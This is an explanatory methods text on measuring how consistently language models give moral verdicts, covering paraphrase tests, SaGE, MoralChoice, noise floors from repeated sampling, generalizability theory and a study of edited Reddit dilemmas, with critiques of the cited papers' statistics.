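Jin and colleagues used several of these scores in their study of whom a self-driving car should save. To limit costs, they ran the paraphrase test on only two of their 19 models, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B, and in 14 of their 107 languages, ranging from English and Chinese to Khmer, Yoruba and Uyghur. Each scenario appeared with five paraphrases of its opening sentence, and the temperature was 0.

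| Score | Result |
|---|---|
| Samples in which at least four of the five paraphrases agree | 75.9% |
| Pairwise accuracy | 81% |
| Pairwise F1 score | 78% |
| Average Fleiss' kappa | 0.56 |

The first line is a lenient version of consistency, because it includes samples where one paraphrase in five reversed the choice of who should die. The other lines make it possible to estimate how many samples had no reversal. When fewer than four of the five answers agree, at most four of the ten pairs match. If the 81% is simply the share of matching pairs, it follows that all five answers agreed in somewhere between 65% and 76% of samples. (The F1 score is a variant of accuracy that gives more weight to rare answers.)

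An agreement of 0.81 and a kappa of 0.56 imply a chance agreement of roughly 0.57, which two options chosen about 68% and 32% of the time would produce. The verdicts were therefore not very lopsided, so the prevalence paradox does not explain why kappa is so much lower than the raw agreement. Jin and colleagues describe the outputs as relatively consistent and cite a common convention that calls a kappa above 0.4 moderate and one above 0.6 substantial. "Moderate" is a generous label for this level of agreement when the verdicts decide who lives.

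The paraphrases changed only one introductory sentence, not the two groups of potential victims, so disagreement in about a quarter of the samples is a fairly large effect for a small change. Something other than sensitivity to wording may better explain some of the disagreement, since one of the five openings mentioned risk instead of death and translation could have added further differences. Llama 3 70B was more consistent than the smaller model. Both models are from 2024, and the test does not show how the other 17 would have done.

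### SaGE: scoring answers in free text

All the scores so far need a verdict for each answer. When people ask a chatbot about a family quarrel, they usually get several paragraphs, and two answers may agree in some respects and differ in others. SaGE (Semantic Graph Entropy) scores such answers without first sorting them into categories. Bonagiri and colleagues published it in May 2024, and it works in six steps.

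1. A model writes five paraphrases of a moral question (in this case Vicuna, with an automatic filter for quality).
2. The model under test answers each paraphrase in its own words.
3. A language model reads each question with its answer and writes a "rule of thumb", a short general judgment about right and wrong that the answer seems to follow. If an answer blames Dana because her brother was relying on her, the rule might be "You should keep promises to your family."
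4. Another model turns each rule into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that works like a position in space. Texts with similar meanings should end up close together.
5. The rules become the points of a graph, and every pair of points has a distance. The distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, so it is 0 for identical texts and about 1 for unrelated ones.
6. A formula combines the distances into one score.

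The formula begins with each rule's share of the total distance, which is large for a rule that is far from the others. If $d_{ij}$ is the distance between rules $i$ and $j$, the shares and the average distance are

$$p_i = \frac{\sum_j d_{ij}}{\sum_k \sum_j d_{kj}}, \qquad D = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} d_{ij}$$

and the score is

$$\text{SaGE} = 1 - D \times \frac{-\sum_i p_i \log p_i}{\log n}$$

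This version uses distances, as in the early paper by Bonagiri and colleagues, and divides by $\log n$, as in the final one. The equations printed in the final paper use similarities instead of distances. This must be a mistake, because five identical answers would then not score 1, and higher scores are supposed to mean more consistency.

Despite its name, the score depends mostly on the average distance. The fraction on the right is a normalised entropy. It equals 1 when all the rules are equally far apart, which makes SaGE equal to $1 - D$, and it falls below 1 when the distance is concentrated on a few outliers. If four rules are identical and a fifth is at distance 1 from each of them, the average distance is 0.4, the fraction is 0.86, and SaGE is about 0.66, compared with 0.60 for pairwise agreement. SaGE is therefore close to pairwise agreement, but it uses degrees of similarity instead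 of a plain match or mismatch, and it gives slightly less weight to disagreements that come from a single outlier.

### What SaGE found in 2024

Bonagiri and colleagues applied the method to eleven models, from the small OPT models to GPT-4. The results describe models from 2022 and 2023.

The highest score was 0.681, for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Bonagiri and colleagues concluded from it that even the best models were morally inconsistent. That figure, however, comes from applying the formula directly to the answers and skipping the rules of thumb. On the rules, which are the distinctive part of the method, the order changes:

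| Model | SaGE on answers | SaGE on rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.681 | 0.478 |
| GPT-4 | 0.641 | 0.438 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.595 | 0.575 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.584 | 0.563 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.405 | 0.407 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.362 | 0.452 |
| OPT 13B | 0.312 | 0.318 |

GPT-4 drops from second place to fifth. The comparison between the two OpenAI models is doubtful in any case, because GPT-4 scores 0.681 and GPT-3.5 Turbo 0.641 in the early paper, but the two numbers are swapped in the final paper. Both models' scores also come from only a tenth of the questions. The five OPT models' scores rose steadily with size, from 0.243 to 0.312 on the answers.

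The score of 0.681 is calculated from distances between texts, not from a count of failures, so it is not a percentage of consistent answers. Bonagiri (2025) treats it as one in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, a thesis that retells the work, and infers that the best models fail to reason consistently more than 30% of the time. It is more useful to compare 0.681 with 0.860, the score the paraphrased questions themselves received when Bonagiri and colleagues applied the formula to them in the early paper.

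To check the score against human judgment, Bonagiri and colleagues had three annotators mark whether the two answers in each pair meant the same thing, using answers to 500 questions. The annotators agreed closely with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.868. The researchers then calculated how well SaGE tracked these judgments compared with BLEU and ROUGE, two older measures that count shared words and phrases, and BERTScore, which compares meanings word by word.

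| Score | Correlation with human judgments, from rules | Correlation with human judgments, from answers |
|---|---|---|
| SaGE | 0.592 | 0.561 |
| BERTScore | 0.527 | 0.522 |
| ROUGE | 0.476 | 0.459 |
| BLEU | 0.412 | 0.391 |

Measures that count shared words unsurprisingly do worst. "Dana is at fault" and "Dana is not at fault" share almost all their words, and Bonagiri notes that such measures can give high scores to answers that contradict each other. SaGE does best, but its lead over BERTScore is small, and its correlation of 0.592 accounts for only about 35% of the variation in the human judgments. The annotators judged whether two answers meant the same thing, which is stricter than whether they reached the same verdict, so two answers that blame Dana for different reasons would count as different.

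In another experiment, Bonagiri and colleagues varied the temperature from 0 to 1.5. As the temperature rose, consistency fell, as expected, across five repeats of the identical question, but it hardly changed across five paraphrases. They conclude that moral consistency is an intrinsic property of a model and that changing the sampling method won't fix it. The second claim is convincing, since answers to different paraphrases stayed different even at temperature 0. But the stable score across paraphrases also has a less interesting explanation. If the answers already differ a lot in wording at temperature 0, some extra randomness can't make the wording differ much more, even if it makes the underlying verdicts less steady.

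Bonagiri and colleagues also tried to raise consistency by giving GPT-3.5 a human-written rule of thumb with each question. The score rose from 0.438 to 0.548. Part of this increase is almost automatic, because a model that receives the same rule with all five paraphrases is likely to repeat it in all five answers. The size of the gain is also uncertain, because GPT-3.5 scored 0.478 without a rule in the paper's main results, though on a different selection of questions. They present the experiment as a naive method that shows improvement is possible, and advise against building moral systems this way.

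### Where SaGE can go wrong

The main risk is that embeddings put opposite verdicts close together. "You should keep a promise to your brother even if something better comes up" and "You need not keep a promise to your brother if something better comes up" have the same topic and nearly the same words, and an embedding largely reflects topic. The following table applies the formula to invented distances to show what can happen:

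| Five rules of thumb | Distance between rules that differ | Pairwise agreement of verdicts | SaGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Same verdict in five different wordings | 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Four identical, one opposite but close by | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Four identical, one on an unrelated topic | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.66 |

The model that gives the same verdict every time scores 0.70, while the model that reverses itself once scores 0.93. How often the less consistent model scores higher depends on the embedding model. Bonagiri and colleagues chose one with extra training on sentence pairs that people had labeled as implying or contradicting each other, which should help it separate statements with opposite meanings. One could test this directly by negating a few hundred rules, rewording a few hundred others, and checking whether the embeddings of the negated rules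 are further from the originals than those of the reworded rules.

Evasive answers cause a related problem. A model that responds to every paraphrase with the same paragraph about how people see these things differently will get a high score without giving a verdict. Such stock phrases may be one reason the two OpenAI models did so well on the raw answers and lost their lead on the rules, but there is no way to tell from the published scores.

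The rules add variation because a language model writes them. Bonagiri and colleagues used Vicuna to write both the rules and the paraphrases. An example in their instructions shows how loosely a rule can be connected to an answer. The question is when it is worth fighting a losing battle, the answer is never, and the rule is "Cowardice saves you from fights you cannot win." Someone else might have written that people should save their strength for fights they can win. If Vicuna wrote one of these rules for the first paraphrase and the other for the second, SaGE would record an inconsistency even though the model had given the same answer twice. SaGE could also miss a real inconsistency if Vicuna wrote the same platitude as the rule for two conflicting answers.

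Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that the rule writer can be inconsistent, but expect the effect to be minor. A researcher could easily measure it by giving the rule writer the same question and answer five times and calculating SaGE on the five rules. Any shortfall from 1 would come from the rule writer alone, and would show how much of a model's apparent inconsistency to discount.

### Turning free text into verdicts

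The alternative is to have a person or a model read each answer and assign it a verdict, such as "at fault", "not at fault" or "no clear verdict", then use the simple scores. Faghih and colleagues do this with factual answers, which they grade as correct, incorrect or not attempted before counting mismatches. A moral study can do the same without an answer key, because the labels only have to record what each answer concluded. Hejabi and colleagues describe an intermediate method from Zhao and colleagues (2024), in which a model judges whether two answers are consistent with each other. The share of consistent pairs then corresponds to pairwise agreement, and the size of the largest group of mutually consistent answers corresponds to the majority share.

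Classifiers also make errors, which lower the scores. If a classifier misreads 5% of answers at random, a model that always gives the same verdict will score 90.5% on pairwise agreement instead of 100%, by the same arithmetic as in the kappa example. But people can estimate a classifier's error rate by reading a sample of answers, whereas they can't confirm that a SaGE score should be 0.68 by reading the five answers it was calculated from. Classified verdicts are therefore better for studying whether people get the same moral advice.

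Classification loses the reasoning. A model might blame Dana in one answer because she broke a promise and in another because concerts are a waste of money. The verdicts match, so the model would count as consistent on a score based on verdicts. In Madur's study, each model answered the identical prompt three times and chose an ethical framework, such as utilitarian or deontological, to describe its judgment. Depending on the model and its reasoning mode, the verdict varied between runs on 0 to 7 of the 100 scenarios, and the framework varied on 4 to 22. The reasons were less stable than the verdicts, so a low score on rules of thumb can be accurate but still be a poor guide to how often the advice would change.

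## Separating the effect of wording from sampling randomness

To measure the noise floor, a researcher sends one form of Dana's question several times and counts how often the verdict changes.

### How much disagreement chance alone produces

Suppose that a model, given one form of the question again and again, blames Dana with probability $p$, where $p$ is at least 0.5, and that the runs are independent. There are three common ways to count changes in its verdict:

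- One run differs from the model's true majority verdict with probability $1-p$.
- Two runs disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$.
- Three runs fail to be unanimous with probability $1-p^3-(1-p)^3$, which simplifies to $3p(1-p)$.

| $p$ | Run against true majority | Two runs disagree | Three runs not unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 18% | 27% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 42% | 63% |
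| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 75% |

A noise floor, such as the one Van Nuenen and Sachdeva estimated for their Reddit dilemmas, has to use the same statistic as the effect. If a model gives its majority verdict with probability $p = 0.9$, two answers to the same wording will differ 18% of the time. Suppose a study compares one answer to the original wording with one answer to a new wording and finds that 20% of verdicts change. The new wording then explains almost none of the change. The same result would look like a substantial framing effect against a floor of 10%, which is how often a single answer differs from the majority verdict. In practice, nobody knows the true majority. If a researcher estimates it from three runs, a fourth run will differ from the estimate 12% of the time at $p = 0.9$, not 10%.

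A short calculation shows what a real wording effect adds. If the model blames Dana with probability $p$ under one form and $q$ under another, one answer to each will disagree with probability

$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) = \big[p(1-p) + q(1-q)\big] + (p-q)^2$$

The part in square brackets is the average of the two forms' noise floors, so wording adds only the square of the difference between $p$ and $q$. With $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.7$, the answers disagree 34% of the time, of which 30 points are noise and 4 come from the difference between the forms. A shift of 20 percentage points in how often the model blames Dana is large, but it barely affects the flip rate. Repeating both forms matters because a researcher who repeated only the original would subtract 18 points and attribute the remaining 16 to the difference between the forms, although 12 of those arise because verdicts under the second form are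 more random.

### Why temperature 0 is not a way out

At a temperature of 0, repeats of one form nearly always agree, but the results can exaggerate or hide the effect of wording because a one-word answer shows only the more likely verdict. If a new wording lowers the probability of "at fault" from 0.51 to 0.49, the verdict at temperature 0 reverses, though someone using the model at temperature 1 would hardly notice a difference. If the probability falls from 0.95 to 0.55, the verdict at temperature 0 stays the same, though at temperature 1 the share of opposite verdicts rises from 5% to 45%. For longer answers, Messing (2026) warns in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that always taking the most likely next token can commit a long chain of reasoning to an early choice that is untypical of the model's answers as a whole.

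Setting the temperature to 0 reduces the variation between runs, but researchers still have to measure what remains because it can affect their results. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, reran four model setups at temperature 0 on 6,596 wordings of 902 math problems. Between 1.2% and 2.3% of the answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. These changes add up when a study scores each problem by the share of its wordings that a model gets right. That share changed for 5.5% to 11.6% of the problems.

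### MoralChoice: two kinds of uncertainty

In their 2023 survey, MoralChoice, Scherrer and colleagues measured a model's uncertainty about a case separately from its sensitivity to the form of the question. They gave 28 models from seven companies 687 clear scenarios and 680 ambiguous ones, each with two possible actions. They asked about each scenario in six forms, using three templates with the actions in both orders. The templates asked the model to choose A or B, to repeat its preferred action word for word, or to answer yes or no to whether it preferred the first action to the second. At temperature 1, each model answered each form five times per clear scenario and ten times per ambiguous one.

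From each form's action likelihoods and their average over the six forms, $\bar p$, Scherrer and colleagues calculate two scores. *QF-E* is the average entropy within a form, and *QF-C* measures how similar the forms' distributions are to the average one. For $F$ forms,

$$\text{QF-E} = \frac{1}{F}\sum_z H(p_z), \qquad \text{QF-C} = 1 - \frac{1}{F}\sum_z \sum_a p_z(a)\log_2\frac{p_z(a)}{\bar p(a)}$$

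where $p_z(a)$ is the likelihood of action $a$ under form $z$, and $H$ is entropy in bits, which for two actions equals the normalised entropy. QF-C is 1 when every form produces the same distribution.

These definitions split the total uncertainty exactly in two. Writing the logarithm of the ratio as a difference gives

$$1 - \text{QF-C} = \frac{1}{F}\sum_z\sum_a p_z(a)\log_2 p_z(a) - \sum_a \bar p(a)\log_2 \bar p(a) = -\,\text{QF-E} + H(\bar p)$$

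and therefore

$$H(\bar p) = \text{QF-E} + (1 - \text{QF-C})$$

The left side is the uncertainty of someone who knows the model but not which form a user will choose. On the right, QF-E is the part that remains once the form is known, and $1 - \text{QF-C}$ is the part due to the form. With two forms:

| Probability of "at fault" under each form | Total entropy | QF-E | 1 − QF-C |
|---|---|---|---|
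| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Averaged over both forms of the question, each model blames Dana half the time. The first model answers consistently within each form but changes its answer between forms, while the second gives mixed answers in both.

### What MoralChoice found

Most models preferred the commonsense action in the clear scenarios and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones, though there were exceptions in both. The two scores help to explain the exceptions in the clear scenarios, where six of the smallest models had unusually high total entropy. Three of them, OpenAI's Ada, Babbage and Curie, were fairly certain within each form but gave different answers across forms. The other three, one from Google and two from the research project BigScience, were consistent across forms but uncertain within them. An average over all the answers would not have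 distinguished these two groups.

Some larger models showed clear preferences even on ambiguous scenarios. GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 also tended to prefer the same actions, with correlations of at least 0.75 between every pair. Scherrer and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences produced this agreement, but did not test this. All the models are now more than three years old.

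Their threshold for consistency was lenient. They counted a model as consistent if its QF-C was at least 0.6, so up to 0.4 bits of entropy could come from the form. On a single item, a model could blame Dana 84% of the time under three forms and 16% under the other three, and still meet the threshold.

Having few runs per form causes an error in the opposite direction. As with the coin-tossing model earlier, entropy estimated from a few answers is too low, and the underestimate is larger for five answers to one form than for thirty answers to six forms. This difference looks like a wording effect. The coin-tossing model should have a QF-E of 1 and a wording part of 0, but these would average about 0.83 and 0.14 with five runs per form, and about 0.92 and 0.06 with ten.

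Missing answers can also look like inconsistency. Scherrer and colleagues recorded a probability of 0.5 when a model gave no valid answer to a form. A model that blamed Dana every time under five forms and refused to answer the sixth would have a wording part of about 0.25 bits, even though it never gave a conflicting verdict. Most models rarely gave invalid answers, but several refused to answer some of the ambiguous scenarios.

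### Subtracting the noise from a difference between forms

A variance calculation can correct for a small number of runs. Suppose a researcher runs each of $F$ forms $M$ times and observes the shares $\hat p_1, \dots, \hat p_F$. Even if the true probability is the same under every form, the shares will differ by chance. The share for a form with true probability $p_f$ has sampling variance $p_f(1-p_f)/M$. On average, the variance between the observed shares therefore equals the true variance between forms plus the average of these sampling variances.

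The true probabilities are unknown, so the researcher has to use the observed shares instead. On average, $\hat p_f(1-\hat p_f)$ is smaller than $p_f(1-p_f)$ by a factor of $(M-1)/M$, and dividing by $M-1$ instead of $M$ corrects for this. If $s^2$ is the variance of the observed shares, calculated with $F-1$ in the denominator, the estimate of the true variance between forms is

$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{form}} = s^2 - \frac{1}{F}\sum_f \frac{\hat p_f(1-\hat p_f)}{M-1}$$

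Suppose the shares of "at fault" answers to six forms of Dana's question are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The shares have a variance of 0.020, and the average of $\hat p_f(1-\hat p_f)$ is 0.193.

| Runs per form | Observed variance | Expected from chance | Corrected variance | Standard deviation between forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.020 | 0.0215 | −0.0015 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.0020 | 0.0180 | 0.13 |

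With ten runs per form, shares ranging from 50% to 90% across forms vary no more than chance would produce. With a hundred runs per form, the same shares indicate a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points between forms. A corrected variance below zero doesn't prove that wording has no effect, since ten runs may be too few to detect one. Researchers should keep negative values when averaging over many items, because replacing each with zero would raise the average.

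The correction agrees with the earlier result for flip rates. On average, the squared difference between two forms is twice the variance between forms. In the hundred-run example, wording therefore raises the disagreement between two single answers by 3.6 points, from 39.1% to 42.7%.

Separating the effect of wording from sampling randomness requires more than one run per form. *Brittlebench* (2026), which covers tasks with correct answers, divides the variation in results into parts for items, prompts and runs. It treats the part it reports for prompts as an upper limit on the effect of prompt changes. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates variation between questions from variation between answers to the same question, and includes a correction for small samples.

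How much a single-run study exaggerates the effect of wording depends on what it measures. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to think of uses for a plastic bottle, using ten prompts and running each 100 times. Differences between prompts explained 36.4% of the variation in how original the ideas were, and differences between repeated runs explained 10.6%. For the number of ideas, the figures were 4.2% and 33.7%. If each prompt had been run only once on a single model, chance would typically have accounted for about 18% of the variance between prompts in originality and about 69% in the number of ideas.

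### Rewording compared with asking again

In October 2026, Faghih and colleagues directly compared the effects of wording and sampling randomness on answers to factual and math questions. Four models answered about 400 questions from three benchmarks. Each question had seven equivalent wordings, and each model answered each wording five times at a temperature of 0.7. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, answers to different wordings differed in correctness more often than repeated answers to the same wording. In the remaining combination, the model got only about 1% of the questions right, so its answers rarely differed in correctness.

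On TruthfulQA, Qwen-3 8B, one of the tested models, gave inconsistent answers in 6.6% of repeats and in 17.2% of comparisons between wordings. By the formula for two forms, the extra 10.6 points are the average squared difference in the probability of a correct answer, so that probability typically differs by about 33 percentage points between two wordings of the same question. Faulty paraphrases could explain only part of the extra inconsistency. Human annotators disagreed with the automatic check on about 2% of the TruthfulQA paraphrases they read, and if all of those had changed the question, about 4% of the comparisons would be affected.

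Using five wordings for five attempts, instead of repeating one, also raised the chance of at least one correct answer by 1.1 to 9.7 percentage points and lowered the chance that all five were correct by 0.5 to 11.3 points. A researcher who repeats only one wording will therefore overestimate how dependable a model is for people who word the question differently. The study does not report the size of this effect for moral verdicts. Models' answers may be closer to an even split on dilemmas than on factual questions, which would also increase the variation from sampling alone.

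### Retest agreement and agreement across stories

Lee (2026), in *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems*, tried to separate the effect of wording from sampling randomness in value judgments. In the values part of the study, eight models at temperature 0 chose between pairs drawn from ten values, such as security, tradition and the welfare of all people. Each set of conditions specified two values, a professional field, a level of severity and a deadline, and came in five variants.

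| Measure | Range across eight models |
|---|---|
| Same choice when repeated after three to four weeks | 91.7% to 98.6% |
| Same choice in all five variants | 57.4% to 69.2% |

Lee concludes that the instability comes mainly from framing. But the first row compares two answers, while the second requires five to match, which is less likely even if a model varies only by chance. The retest figures let us estimate how often five answers would match if all the variation were random. A model with 91.7% retest agreement would give five matching answers between 80% and 84% of the time, depending on whether the randomness were spread evenly across items or concentrated in a few. A model with 98.6% agreement would do so about 97% of the time.

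The second row can also be converted to pairwise agreement. When five answers do not all match, 60% or 40% of the pairs agree, depending on the split. Pairwise agreement between variants must therefore be between 74% and 88% across the eight models. That is still below the retest figures, so the variants do matter, but the gap is much smaller than it appears in the table.

The gap may not measure framing. Lee prompted the model to invent a dilemma that fitted the conditions and then choose, so each of the five variants could produce a new story instead of rewording the same one. If a model chooses security when a hospital faces an attack and tradition when a hospital plans to close its chapel, it has judged two different cases. Lee acknowledges that models could also write stories that favor the value they already prefer, which would make them look more consistent than they are.

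Lee also reports that at least three of the five variants agreed in 100% of cases, and takes this as evidence of stable majority preferences. But with only two options, at least three of any five answers must agree, so random answers would also score 100%.

### What more repeats, forms and items each buy

Once researchers have estimated how much variation comes from each source, they can work out where more data would help. They can do this with *generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for tests of people. The theory treats a measurement as a sample from all those that researchers could have made, for instance with other items or forms, or on another occasion, and gives each source of variation its own variance component.

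Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a model blames the narrator across many everyday conflicts. With $n_I$ items, $n_F$ forms of each and $n_R$ runs of each form, the error variance of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_I}{n_I} + \frac{\sigma^2_F}{n_F} + \frac{\sigma^2_{IF}}{n_I n_F} + \frac{\sigma^2_R}{n_I n_F n_R}$$

The component $\sigma^2_I$ reflects that some conflicts attract more blame than others, and $\sigma^2_F$ that some wordings are harsher on every item. The third component, $\sigma^2_{IF}$, covers wordings that are harsher on some items and milder on others, and $\sigma^2_R$ is sampling randomness. With invented values of 0.10, 0.002, 0.03 and 0.10 for the four components, the designs compare as follows:

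| Design | Answers | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 items, 1 form, 1 run | 100 | 6.6 |
| 100 items, 1 form, 10 runs | 1,000 | 5.8 |
| 1,000 items, 1 form, 1 run | 1,000 | 4.7 |
| 100 items, 10 forms, 1 run | 1,000 | 3.6 |

More runs reduce only the last term, so even an unlimited number would leave an error of 5.7 points. More items reduce every term except the second, because the effect of a harsh wording doesn't average out if every item uses that wording. An ordinary margin of error based on the number of items omits this effect. More forms help most here because $\sigma^2_F$, though small, is divided only by the number of forms.

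One run per form is often enough to estimate an overall average, since extra forms and items also average out the sampling randomness. Repeated runs are essential for measuring how much wording changes the verdict on particular items. With only one run per form, $\sigma^2_{IF}$ and $\sigma^2_R$ are divided by the same number, so the researcher cannot estimate them separately.

Messing applied this approach to two tests and found that extra repeats helped little in either. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, running every question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the same budget for more questions and then more prompts. On a safety test, three models judged whether chatbots' answers were safe. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, while prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5%. Moral studies that use a model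 to turn free text into verdicts may have the same problem, so a second classifier could help more than extra runs. However, these proportions depend heavily on the task. On the safety test, 94% of the answers were rated safe, which leaves less room for disagreement than a set of moral dilemmas would.

### Noise compared with the differences between models

Whether noise matters also depends on what a researcher wants to detect. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, compared it with the differences between models. Their August 2026 study concerns cultural values, such as trust, national pride and the importance of God, though a few questions are openly moral, including how justifiable abortion is. Twelve models answered ten survey questions. For each model and question, Nguyen and Ahmad calculated

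$$\text{noise-to-signal ratio} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}} + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is the standard deviation over ten repeats of one prompt, $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ is the standard deviation over 30 prompts, and $\sigma_{\text{culture}}$ is the standard deviation of the models' average answers. The prompts differed in tone and in who the model was supposed to be, for example "a typical person" or "a world citizen". The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 pairs of model and question that had enough valid answers, or 42%. The highest value was 5.56.

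The formula exaggerates the noise because it adds standard deviations, whereas independent sources of variation combine by adding their variances. For GPT-4o-mini on national pride, the two standard deviations are 0.32 and 0.51, and the spread between models is 0.70. Adding the standard deviations gives a ratio of 1.18. Taking the square root of the sum of their squares gives 0.86, which is below the threshold of 1. Applying this second method to all the published figures reduces the number of pairs above 1 from 49 to 37, or 32% of all pairs. Nguyen and Ahmad chose simple addition as an upper limit on the noise and call this conservative, but because a ratio above 1 counts as a failure, it makes failures look more common.

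For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the error is in the other direction. Its $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is zero on all ten questions, which Nguyen and Ahmad explain by the lack of a seed setting in Anthropic's interface. A seed makes a random draw repeatable, but a researcher can measure how much answers vary without one by sending the same prompt ten times. The zeros are therefore better treated as missing data than as perfect stability. Nguyen and Ahmad accept that Claude's ratios are lower limits. In one of their most striking results, 25 of 29 alternative prompts changed Claude's answer about homosexuality from its answer to the reference prompt. Without measuring how much Claude's answers vary when the same prompt is repeated, it is impossible to say how many of those changes came from the prompts.

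Some of the prompts may also not be equivalent. Someone answering as "a world citizen" could reasonably report less national pride than "a typical person" would. A ratio above 1 means only that a single answer is a poor guide to how a model differs from the others. The average over 30 prompts is much more precise, so the result is a stronger argument against asking each question only once than against using such surveys.

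### When the whole method of asking changes

*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, August 2026) used generalizability theory to study a larger change than rewording: a different method of measuring the preference. The study covered models' welfare preferences, meaning what a model seems to want for itself, and not its moral verdicts on other people's conduct. Hung asked eight models about 15 outcomes, including shutdown, repetitive work and human oversight. Each model faced every outcome five times with each of five measurement methods. In one method, the model chose between two outcomes. In another, it said how much of one outcome it would trade for another.

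Models differ in how they rank the outcomes. Some of these differences persist whichever instrument is used, with a variance of 0.028, while others depend on the instrument, with a variance of 0.196. The instrument-dependent differences make up 87.6% of these two variances combined, but only 18.6% of all the variation in the scores. Variation between repeats accounts for 31.1% of all the variation.

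To estimate the noise floor for this percentage, Hung also simulated 200 studies of the same size in which all five instruments measured the same underlying preferences, so the true percentage was zero. Random error still produced an average estimate of 27.8%, and the estimate exceeded 36.5% in only 5% of the simulations. The observed 87.6% is far above both figures.

The components show how little more repeats would have helped. Hung calculates the share of variance in a model's measured profile that another set of instruments and repeats would reproduce:

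| Instruments | Repeats of each | Share reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.52 |

With five instruments, the figure would stay at or below about 0.42 even with unlimited repeats. Reaching 0.80, a common standard for decisions about individual cases, would take about 38 instruments.

These results come from five models. Hung excluded Claude, Llama and the Llama-based Hermes because too many of their answers could not be scored. Removing any one of the remaining models or any one instrument left the main estimate between 78% and 93%, so no single outlier explains it. However, the estimate depends on how different the instruments are. Forced-choice scores correlated at 0.99 with scores from a question asking the model to predict its own choice, but at only 0.01 with scores from one of the rating methods. The 87.6% therefore can't be used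 to estimate the effect of paraphrasing.

The result also varied greatly between outcomes. On the same kind of scale, the stability of the differences between models was 0.89 for human oversight. It was zero for the deletion of a model's weights (the stored numbers that make up the model), so these instruments could not distinguish one model's preference about deletion from another's.

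## What happens when everyday conflicts are retold

In a study published in March 2026, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested a noise floor on realistic stories, using 2,939 Reddit posts from early 2025 on the forum "Am I the Asshole?". GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, all since overtaken by newer models, judged each original post three times, and the majority verdict became the reference. Each model then judged eleven edited versions of each post once. A few answers were missing, which left 129,156 judgments.

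The verdicts follow the forum's five categories: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or the post leaves out too much to judge. Sachdeva and van Nuenen had already used these categories with seven older models in *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas* (2025). In one post from that study, a woman refuses to go into a shop to buy emergency contraception for her sister, who has social anxiety. Two models blamed the woman, two blamed her sister, two blamed no one and one blamed both.

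In the 2026 study, 12.4% of verdicts on the edited posts differed from the reference. The rate depended heavily on the kind of edit:

| Model | Surface edits | Persuasive additions | Point-of-view rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% |
| All models | 7.5% | 10.8% | 24.3% |

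Two different models judging the same original post disagreed 29% of the time on average, so rewriting a post in a different point of view changed a model's verdict almost as often as switching models did. Two reviewers audited 100 edited texts and found the central conflict intact in all of them, but they disagreed about which texts contained unintended changes.

### Surface edits compared with chance

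The three surface edits add an irrelevant sentence, change a trivial detail or delete a sentence of background. They flipped 7.5% of answers, and Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that this rate lies largely within the noise floor, which they put at 8.3% on average and from 3.9% to 13.4% across models. But they calculated the two rates differently. The noise floor is the share of posts on which a model's three runs were not unanimous, while a flip is a single answer that differs from the majority of those runs.

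The first of these happens more often by chance: 27% of the time, compared with 12%, in the earlier example of a model that gives one verdict with probability $p = 0.9$. In general, with two possible verdicts, the ratio of the chance flip rate to the reported floor is

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,[1+4p(1-p)]}{3p(1-p)} = \frac{1+4p(1-p)}{3}$$

This is close to one third when the model is nearly certain and reaches two thirds when it is evenly split, so for any mix of posts the chance flip rate lies between one third and two thirds of the floor. The last column below is this reference's calculation from that range and does not appear in the study.

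| Model | Flips after surface edits | Reported floor | Flips expected from chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 3.9% | 1.3% to 2.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 6.2% | 2.1% to 4.1% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 13.4% | 4.5% to 8.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6% | 9.8% | 3.3% to 6.5% |
| All models | 7.5% | 8.3% | 2.8% to 5.5% |

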